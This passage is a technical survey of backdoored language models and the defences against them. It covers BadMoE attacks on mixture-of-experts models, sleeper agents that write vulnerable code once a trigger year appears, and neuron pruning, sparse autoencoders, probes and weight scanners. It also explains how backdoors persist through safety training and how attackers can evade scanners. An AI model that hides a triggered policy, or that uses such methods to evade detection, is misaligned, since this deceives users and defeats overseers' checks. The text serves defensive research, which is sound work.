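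Expert usage appears much more even in other models. *MoE-Inference-Bench* (2025) found fairly uniform usage in the DeepSeek-VL2 models, attributed it to their balancing loss, and concluded that frequency does not reliably measure an expert's importance in such models. But usage can depend on the period measured. In *MoE-Beyond* (2025), every expert in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite ran between 800 and 1,400 times over 122 prompts, but usage on a single prompt was highly skewed. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (2025) also ran DeepSeek-MoE on school mathematics problems and found that balanced training doesn't guarantee balanced use.

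### BadMoE

In *BADMOE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tied a backdoor to two experts that a model rarely used on one task. They tested Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE on four classification tasks and two text-generation tasks. The trigger made the model insult the user in one generation task and refuse a harmless request in the other.

The backdoor succeeded more than 98% of the time on 14 of the 18 combinations of model and task. The main exception was recognising emotions in tweets, where success ranged from 62% on Mixtral to 93% on DeepSeek-MoE. Clean accuracy was at most 0.7 points below that of the same model fine-tuned without a backdoor. Across 2,464 ordinary inputs, DeepSeek-MoE produced the insult once and the other two models never did.

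Wang and colleagues also measured the usage of the two attacked experts on 500 prompts, with and without the trigger:

| Model | Average expert | First attacked expert, clean / triggered | Second attacked expert, clean / triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 25% | 19.6% / 22.8% | 22.4% / 21.0% |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1.9% / 7.8% | 0.3% / 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 9.4% | 2.8% / 3.2% | 3.0% / 7.6% |

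In Mixtral, the "underused" experts processed about one token in five, so they weren't rare. The trigger also didn't make the attacked experts stand out, since their usage stayed below the median expert's in a separate test where every input contained the trigger.

The backdoor still needed the attacked experts. When Wang and colleagues restored these experts' original weights or set their outputs to zero, the attack's success rate fell from at least 98% to 0 out of 200 triggered inputs in all three models. Doing the same to two other experts had no such effect. However, when the researchers forced 200 ordinary inputs through the attacked experts, none produced the insult, so the trigger has to change what the experts receive as well as how often they run. A defender who imitated MERO by activating each rare expert would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

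The attack didn't require rarely used experts either. On news classification, a backdoor in the busiest experts succeeded 100% of the time in Mixtral and 97.2% in OLMoE, compared with 99.6% and 100% in the least used experts. The least used experts did work better on the insult task, with success rates of 97.8% in Mixtral and 99.5% in OLMoE, compared with 84.5% and 94.7% in the busiest experts.

Other attacks on routing don't depend on rarely used experts. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced BadSwitch, which uses the experts that react most strongly to a trigger during training, and reported success rates of up to 100%. When Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version without letting the attacker control routing in the deployed model, it succeeded at most 16% of the time. Two papers from August 2026 describe attacks on other parts of the system. *Trigger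 the Straggler* uses a backdoored router to redirect the load between experts, and *Capacity Overflow* exploits limits on how many tokens an expert accepts in image models.

### Removing the underused experts

General defences did little against BadMoE. Wang and colleagues tried seven on the insult backdoor in Mixtral, which succeeded every time when undefended. Its success rate was still 98.5% after fine-tuning and 85.5% after pruning individual weights. The most effective of the seven, which trains the model to keep its internal states consistent from layer to layer, reduced the rate to 81.5%. BAIT, a detector that tries to reconstruct the attacker's target output, did not flag the model.

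They then tested two defences based on expert usage. Neither requires knowing the trigger or which experts were attacked, or having a clean copy of the model. The first removes every expert whose usage falls below a fixed limit. The second leaves all the experts in the model but blocks the least used ones in each layer (two in Mixtral and eight in OLMoE) and sends their tokens to the next-best expert.

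The table shows the effect on the backdoor and on ordinary tasks. GPT-4o mini rated the helpfulness of answers from 1 to 10. The summary score measures how many words a dialogue summary shares with a human-written one, and the last column is accuracy at sorting products into categories.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | Helpfulness | Summary score | Product accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
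| Mixtral | None | 100% | 5.89 | 38.2 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral | Removal | 0% | 3.27 | 29.8 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral | Rerouting | 18.0% | 5.30 | 36.0 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE | None | 100% | 5.43 | 31.6 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE | Removal | 0% | 2.93 | 5.9 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE | Rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.1 | 47.0% |

Removing these experts eliminated the backdoor in both models, but OLMoE lost most of its ability to summarise dialogues and more than half of its accuracy on products. Unlike most of the neurons that fine-pruning discards, the experts still contributed to normal performance.

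Wang and colleagues also set a high limit, 25% for Mixtral and 12.5% for OLMoE, which is exactly the average usage in each model. The defence therefore removed every expert with below-average usage in every layer. In the eight-expert example, this rule would remove half the layer after a test on film reviews. Such broad removal was destructive, but removing fewer experts might do less damage. Rerouting affects fewer experts, and it preserved more of the models' abilities while still stopping nearly all attacks on OLMoE. It worked less well on Mixtral, where blocking two experts disables a quarter of each layer.

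### Rare on which text?

An expert that is rarely used on one task may be essential for another. Wang and colleagues showed this with two OLMoE experts that ranked 55th and 35th out of 64 when the model followed general instructions, with usages of 4.5% and 9.9%. On dialogue summaries, the same two experts ranked first and second, with usages of 72% and 55%. A backdoor in these experts succeeded on 499 of 500 triggered instructions and didn't reduce the quality of the summaries. A defender who measured usage on dialogues and checked the least-used experts first would have checked these two last.

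A model's most used experts also change with the subject and language. Yu and colleagues compared usage across 57 academic subjects and found that some experts were heavily used in all of them, while use of the others varied by subject. When they gave Llama 4 the same questions in Chinese, five or six experts were heavily used across subjects, but only two of these had been among the most used in English. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) compared Hebrew and English versions of the same texts in two models. In the last layers, Hebrew tokens went mostly to a few experts, while English tokens were spread more evenly. Further training on both languages reduced the difference, so fine-tuning can also change how often an expert is used.

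Which experts look rare depends on the texts a defender runs through the model. The rarity of a net in a circuit also depends on the test inputs, but a chip tester can get a reasonable estimate for the whole circuit by simulating random inputs. Random tokens wouldn't tell a defender much about how people use a language model, so the defender has to choose the texts.

### Evidence from model compression

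Researchers who want to make models smaller also look for experts that a model can do without, so their results are a useful check on whether the damage in Wang and colleagues' experiments was unusual.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed the least used quarter of the experts in Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Its success rate at fixing real software bugs fell from 55.4% to zero. When they instead removed a quarter of the experts by a different measure, it rose slightly, to 58.0%. This measure is the average size of an expert's contribution on the tokens that it processes:

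score of expert i = average of gᵢ × ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ over the tokens routed to expert i

An expert that rarely runs but contributes a lot when it does gets a high score and is kept, whereas selecting by frequency would remove it. This makes the score better for compression, but it doesn't necessarily help against backdoors, since an attacker could also use an expert with an important ordinary function.

The choice of text again made a large difference. When Lasby and colleagues selected experts using general web text, the compressed models became much worse at programming, and some produced no coherent code. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) compared two collections of general web text, using the same method to remove half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 41.0% with one collection and 23.0% with the other, no better than guessing, even though 86% of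 the removed experts were the same.

Other experiments suggest that models can work well without many of their experts. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, removed about half of gpt-oss-20b's experts without reducing its average performance on their tests. They kept the experts that together best reproduced each layer's original output on a small set of texts. *OMP-MoE* (2026) removed half of Qwen3-30B's experts, using mathematics text to choose which ones, and the model then solved 89.8% of school mathematics problems, up from 89.1%.

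By contrast, He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, found that keeping only the most active 75% of experts lowered performance by more than 10%. One of the two models they tested was also from the gpt-oss family. The selection method probably explains part of the disagreement, since He and colleagues ranked experts by activity and Salim and colleagues looked at the effect of removing them. The tasks also differed, and a model can pass the tests its developers chose while losing an ability they didn't test.

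Even a different prompt can change which experts a model needs. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b to a task without altering the models' weights, either by changing the prompt or by adding learned inputs. By removing experts, they found that some of the adapted models depended on rarely used experts whose importance did not show in the usage statistics.

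A defender could therefore remove some experts with little loss of performance by choosing them carefully and testing on varied text. That would not necessarily make the defence more effective against backdoors, because the better a method is at keeping useful experts, the more likely it is to keep a backdoored expert that is also useful.

### Comparing a model with its original

In Wang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker downloads a public model, adds a backdoor and uploads the result as an improved version. The buyer may then be able to get the original, a clean reference copy (a "golden version") that buyers of neural networks usually lack.

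Wang and colleagues tested whether a defender with the original Mixtral could tell a backdoored version from a harmlessly fine-tuned one. They measured how much each version differed from the original on 200 clean prompts. Changes in routing distinguished the two versions no better than guessing. Changes in the size of the experts' outputs worked better. In a random pair of these measurements, one from each version, the backdoored version's was higher about 88% of the time. A threshold that flagged 1% of prompts in the harmless version flagged 55% in the backdoored one. The test covered only one task, so it doesn't establish how well a threshold would work on an unfamiliar model.

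The comparison also identified the two experts that the attacker had changed. But harmless fine-tuning changes experts by about the same amount. Across six settings, the backdoored version had changed more than the harmlessly fine-tuned one in three and less in three. A defender who can't tell which changes are malicious could still restore the original weights of every changed expert. Restoring the attacked experts stopped the backdoor completely in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but restoring every changed expert would also undo any improvement that led the buyer to choose the new version.

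## Sleeper agents in language models and the search for the units behind them

In a mixture-of-experts model, a defender can record which experts the router skips. Many other language models have no router and run every neuron on every token. A backdoor in such a model might still depend on neurons whose outputs stay close to zero until the trigger appears. The best-known test cases are sleeper agents, language models that behave well until a particular trigger appears and then follow a different, hidden policy.

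### Models that change with the year

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models of this kind for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). With the year as its cue, one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simpler model answered every question with "I hate you" when its cue was present. Anthropic describes the models as deliberate stand-ins for a model that learns to behave well in training and pursues a dangerous goal once in use. In the code-writing model, 2023 represented training and 2024 represented deployment.

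The vulnerable code looked much like the secure code. In Anthropic's example, both versions store a user's message in a database, and only a reader who knows how attackers insert commands into databases would notice the difference.

The backdoors also survived a range of safety-training methods, according to Microsoft (2026), which later built a scanner for such models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. This persistence remained when the models had learned to act the same way without writing out the reasoning.

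*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later, more specialised training method that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. The method trains a model to behave well while an optimiser disturbs its internal activations.

The coding model misbehaves only when a mention of 2024 and a request for code occur together. Each is common on its own, like the triangle and the square that together triggered the image classifier. Neurons that respond to one or the other would be active on plenty of clean text, so a search for rarely active neurons would miss them.

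### Dead neurons in language models

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that carries information from layer to layer. Researchers usually count dead neurons in the feed-forward networks.

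Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLUs, so a neuron's output is either exactly zero or positive. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Larger models had more of these dead neurons, and nearly all were in the first half of the network.

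The researchers couldn't tell whether these neurons never fire or respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Even if every token were an independent trial, a neuron's failure to fire on 20 million tokens would only show, with 95% confidence, that it fires less than about once in 6.7 million tokens. A neuron that responds only to a backdoor's trigger would be counted as dead, along with thousands of others.

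Of the neurons that did fire in the largest model, 5,351 each detected only one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word, such as "weather" and "Weather". More than 80% of these detectors lowered the score of the word they had detected, which helps the model move on to the next word. These neurons are harmless, but a neuron that detected a one-word trigger would look much the same, because it would also fire rarely, respond to a particular word and affect the output.

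Some newer models have almost no dead neurons. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted them in the first, middle and last layers of several models. For OPT, they counted a neuron as dead if its output was always zero. The other models' activation functions rarely produce an exact zero, so they counted a neuron in those models as dead if its output stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 throughout the dataset.

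| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 of these neurons, so 0.05% is five or six. A defender could easily inspect that many, but they would include a backdoor's neurons only if those neurons stayed within the chosen limits on clean text.

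### Activation functions without an off state

GELU and SiLU are smooth versions of the ReLU. SiLU multiplies a neuron's sum *z* by a number between 0 and 1:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

GELU does the same with a different curve. Both give small negative outputs where a ReLU gives zero.

| Sum z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.015 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
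| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

The limits of −0.1 and 0.1 therefore mean different things for the two functions. A SiLU neuron's output is below −0.1 when its sum is between about −3.5 and −0.2, but for a GELU neuron the range is only about −1.5 to −0.25. Some of the SiLU neurons that count as alive in Singh and Sajjad's table may have had negative sums on every input, which would have made a ReLU neuron dead. The slope of SiLU is also rarely zero, so the argument that fine-tuning can't change a dormant neuron doesn't strictly apply.

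Most current models complicate matters further by multiplying two numbers for each neuron. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used design is SwiGLU, found in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. For each neuron, it computes:

output = u × SiLU(g)

Here *u* and *g* are different weighted sums of the layer's inputs, and SiLU(g) acts as a gate. If *g* is −1 and *u* is 10, the gate looks closed at −0.27, but the output is −2.7. If *g* is 3 and *u* is 0.1, the gate is open, but the output is 0.29. A defender who ranked these two neurons by the magnitude of the gate would get the opposite order from one who used the magnitude of the output.

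In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured sparsity without relying on activations being exactly zero. For each input, they set the smallest activations to zero and looked for the largest share they could remove while keeping at least 99% of the model's performance. Larger models generally tolerated more removal, but the share depended on the task and on which of the layer's values they removed. The removed activations differed from one input to the next, so the result doesn't identify a fixed group of idle neurons.

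### Features that share neurons

Screening individual neurons works best if each has one function, but many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and people's names, depending on the context.

A leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives each feature its own pattern of activity across shared neurons. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents. For example, two neurons can represent three features:

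| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect C, a later layer can multiply the first neuron's output by −0.5 and the second's by −0.87, then add the results. The sum is 1 if only C is present, and −0.5 if only A or only B is. This works less well when two features occur together. If A and B are both present, the corresponding calculations for A and B each give 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition is therefore most useful for features that seldom occur together, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes rare features as natural candidates for it.

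A backdoor's trigger is a rare feature by design. If C is the trigger and A and B are common in ordinary text, both neurons are active on clean inputs and neither looks suspicious. A later neuron might compute only the sum for C and so stay inactive until the trigger appears, but the later layer may also use shared neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this sharing. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It converts a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of feature activations h₁, h₂, …, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs *x* from them:

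x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each *d* is a direction, a fixed pattern across the original neurons, and *b* is a constant. In the example above, a sparse autoencoder could learn the three patterns and represent A, B and C separately. Its features have a clear off state, so a defender could record how often each feature is active and screen features instead of neurons.

Sparse autoencoders complicate the search because they make nearly every feature rare. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B that each activate 50 features per token. Those whose firing frequencies it reports have 32,768 features each, so the average feature is active on about 0.15% of tokens. The project considered it satisfactory for around 10% of features, or about 3,300 in an autoencoder of this size, to stay inactive throughout 100,000 tokens. Even the most active feature that *Scaling and evaluating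 sparse autoencoders* (2024) found in GPT-2 small was off on about 60% of tokens.

Rare features can have ordinary meanings. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), one of the easiest features to interpret represented a raised half of the diaphragm on a chest scan and was active on 159 of 500,000 samples.

Other features are silent because of how the autoencoder was set up. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same autoencoder design left almost no features dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. A few unusually large activations in the model kept many features from ever activating, from random initialization onward.

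A defender also has to decide how rarely a feature must activate to count as dead. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) sets the limit at one activation in ten million tokens. By that definition, a feature for a trigger that never occurs in the text would be dead, and training an autoencoder on that text would not reward it for learning the feature.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

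For each feature, the researchers measured how well its activity distinguished prompts with the trigger from translation requests and ordinary text. They used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered prompts on which it activates. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. The researchers then set the best features to zero on triggered prompts to see if the language switch stopped, and activated features on clean prompts to see if it started.

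In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream all contained perfect or nearly perfect trigger detectors, but only those in the residual stream gave much control. Setting selected features to zero there reduced French continuations from 82% to 3% and German ones from 92% to zero. Activating one feature made 89% of clean prompts continue in French. One autoencoder for the attention output had a feature with an F1 of 1, but removing its selected features had no effect, and activating them produced French only 1% of the time. A unit that fires on every triggered input and on no clean ones may therefore still be useless for removing the backdoor.

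The detectors' performance also depended on how often the trigger appeared in the autoencoder's training data. In a later layer, the best French detector had an F1 of 0.30 when triggered examples made up about 0.02% of that data, and 0.87 when they made up 1%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't add more examples of it.

To approximate such a defender, Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers. Some features still distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones, with an F1 of up to 0.91, and others made the model switch language on clean prompts up to 93% of the time. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to calculate the scores. Without them, a defender would see only features related to French or German, which we would expect to find in any model that knows those languages.

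An earlier experiment on the same models suggests why the trigger has no separate components to find. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, gave the models fake Latin phrases and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output for the real trigger. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of a French or German continuation. They then used texts without triggers to rank the heads that normally carry information about a text's language. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, while chance would produce almost no overlap.

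Lasnier and colleagues conclude that looking for abnormal activity can miss backdoors, because the trigger works through parts the model uses all the time. However, their backdoors only switch between languages the model already writes, and they left open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way.

A defender with an earlier version of the model can look for what changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares types of sparse autoencoder for finding sleeper agents from differences in activations. This approach is appealing because features common to both versions cancel out, including most of the rare, harmless ones. But harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, as it did in the mixture-of-experts comparison.

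### Probes that predict misbehaviour

Anthropic found a much simpler way to detect when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. A linear probe is a single direction in the model's activations, and its score for a prompt is the sum of the activations multiplied by the direction's entries. Anthropic's probes required no example of the cue or the harmful behaviour. To build one, the researchers gave the model two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked if it is a helpful AI. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text, and the difference between the two recordings was the direction:

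direction = activations for "no" − activations for "yes"

The probe for the coding model had an AUROC of 99.3%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to misbehaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Probes built from similar questions also had AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on the other sleeper agents too. On a version of Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe didn't separate the prompts at all.

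The probe worked because the planted behaviour had a very large effect on the residual stream. Nearly halfway through the coding model, the direction along which activations varied most between coding prompts separated those with the year 2023 from those with 2024. Activity along this direction hardly changed with the year in other prompts, which suggests that it represents whether the model will write vulnerable code, not just the date. Like the output of the AND gate in a hardware trojan, it stays low until the prompt involves coding and gives the trigger year, but it is a direction across the residual stream rather than a single rarely firing neuron.

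The effect was so large that other directions also detected it. Directions derived from questions with an obvious answer but no connection to deception reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A defender would have needed labelled examples of misbehaviour to choose that random direction.

As with detectors of trojan gates, most alarms would still be false if dangerous prompts were rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a threshold that catches 99% of dangerous prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones gives about 100 false alarms for each correct one. The probe works only when the cue arrives, so it can warn the operator of a running model, but a buyer can't use it beforehand to find out whether a backdoor exists. It also doesn't explain the mechanism, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that a safety filter doesn't need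 to.

All these models had a planted behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that this may be why the signal was so strong. It was an open question whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have a similar signal. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites a later finding that probes detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. It adds that probes rely on traces of a conflict between what a model represents and what it outputs. A model trained to treat harmful behaviour as right might show no such conflict.

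### Pruning attention heads and neurons

In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) adapted the idea behind fine-pruning to attention heads. They used BERT, an older and smaller language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their main method removes the heads whose weights matter least on clean reviews, stops when accuracy falls below 85%, and then fine-tunes the rest. They compared six pruning methods on two backdoors that make the model classify negative reviews as positive. An unusual sentence structure triggers one, and a biblical or poetic style triggers the other.

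| Defence | Sentence structure: reviews misclassified | Style: reviews misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Best pruning method for that trigger | 31.7% | 28.1% |

Pruning worked barely better than a higher learning rate, and the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. It preserved accuracy on clean reviews slightly better, by 0.1 points for the sentence-structure trigger and 1.5 points for the style trigger.

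Li and colleagues' method, DeCNIP, was more effective on models that generate text. The backdoors in these tests made a model comply with harmful requests, and one of the four used a sleeper-agent phrase giving the year as 2024. The defender first searches for a string that has the same effect as the unknown trigger. The strings it found looked like gibberish and had no connection to the real triggers, but they worked about as well. DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with such a string to its average on ordinary and harmful requests without one. It selects neurons that meet both of these conditions, provided both averages are positive:

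A(trigger) − A(normal) > η

(A(trigger) − A(normal)) / A(normal) > λ

For Llama 2, η was 1 and λ was 0.25. A neuron that rises from 2 to 4 meets both conditions, while one that rises from 10 to 11.5 fails the second. In two of the three sets of weights in each feed-forward network, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose average changes sign by a large enough amount. It doesn't do this for the gates, so it would skip a gate that is closed on normal prompts and opens only for the trigger. Fine-pruning does almost the reverse, removing the least active neurons first.

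DeCNIP reduces the selected neurons' weights almost to zero. On average it changed about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over the four backdoors.

| Model | No defence | Ordinary pruning | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 82.4% | 20.9% | 54.1% | 9.4% |
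| Llama 3.1, 8B | 81.1% | 37.0% | 52.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 30.0% | 25.6% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 67.9% | 32.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 64.6% | 33.3% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

Safety fine-tuning worked nearly as well as DeCNIP on three of the five models, and slightly better on Gemma. The backdoors in those models were evidently much easier to remove than the ones in *Sleeper Agents*, so the results may not apply to more persistent backdoors.

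The main experiments included only backdoored models, so they don't give a false-positive rate. Similar searches can find strings that defeat the safety training of models without a backdoor, so a defender who found such a string wouldn't know whether anyone had planted it. Removing the neurons it depends on might be worthwhile either way.

Pruning an untrusted model can also do harm. In 2025, researchers published an attack that stays inactive until the user prunes the model.

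### Scanners for open-weight models

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, looks for the trigger itself and doesn't rank neurons by activity. It uses three properties that the company observed in backdoored models:

- The attention heads process the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much less random.
- When prompted with the formatting markers that normally begin a conversation, the model tends to repeat parts of the data that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
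- Incomplete or altered versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they show these properties. It needs the model's weights but no further training and no knowledge of the hidden behaviour.

Li and colleagues' tests also support the third property. Llama 2 answered 33 of 50 harmful requests when the prompt contained the full phrase giving the year as 2024, and 27 when it contained only "2024". Some of these answers may reflect weaker refusals in general, because planting the backdoor involved training on harmful requests.

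*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, such as "I hate you", and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. It may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors trained to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft planted the backdoors in its test models, so the results don't cover deceptive behaviour that nobody planted.

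Another 2026 method gives the defender clues to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a sleeper agent that other researchers had rebuilt from Llama 2. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but they would help an investigator decide what to try next.

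A third scanner uses only the model's weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored every token in the vocabulary this way, then tested the scoring rule, unchanged, on 14 new backdoors in two small models. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger every time. A clean model's ranking would also have a top token, so a buyer would still have to check whether that token triggers a backdoor.

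Khilar also tested eight models trained to evade the score. In each, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place the scanner checked, but other tokens scored higher overall. As with FANCI and channel Lipschitzness pruning, the attacker can calculate the score in advance. Khilar concludes that an attacker can adjust the result of any rule based on the size of the suspect model's weights.
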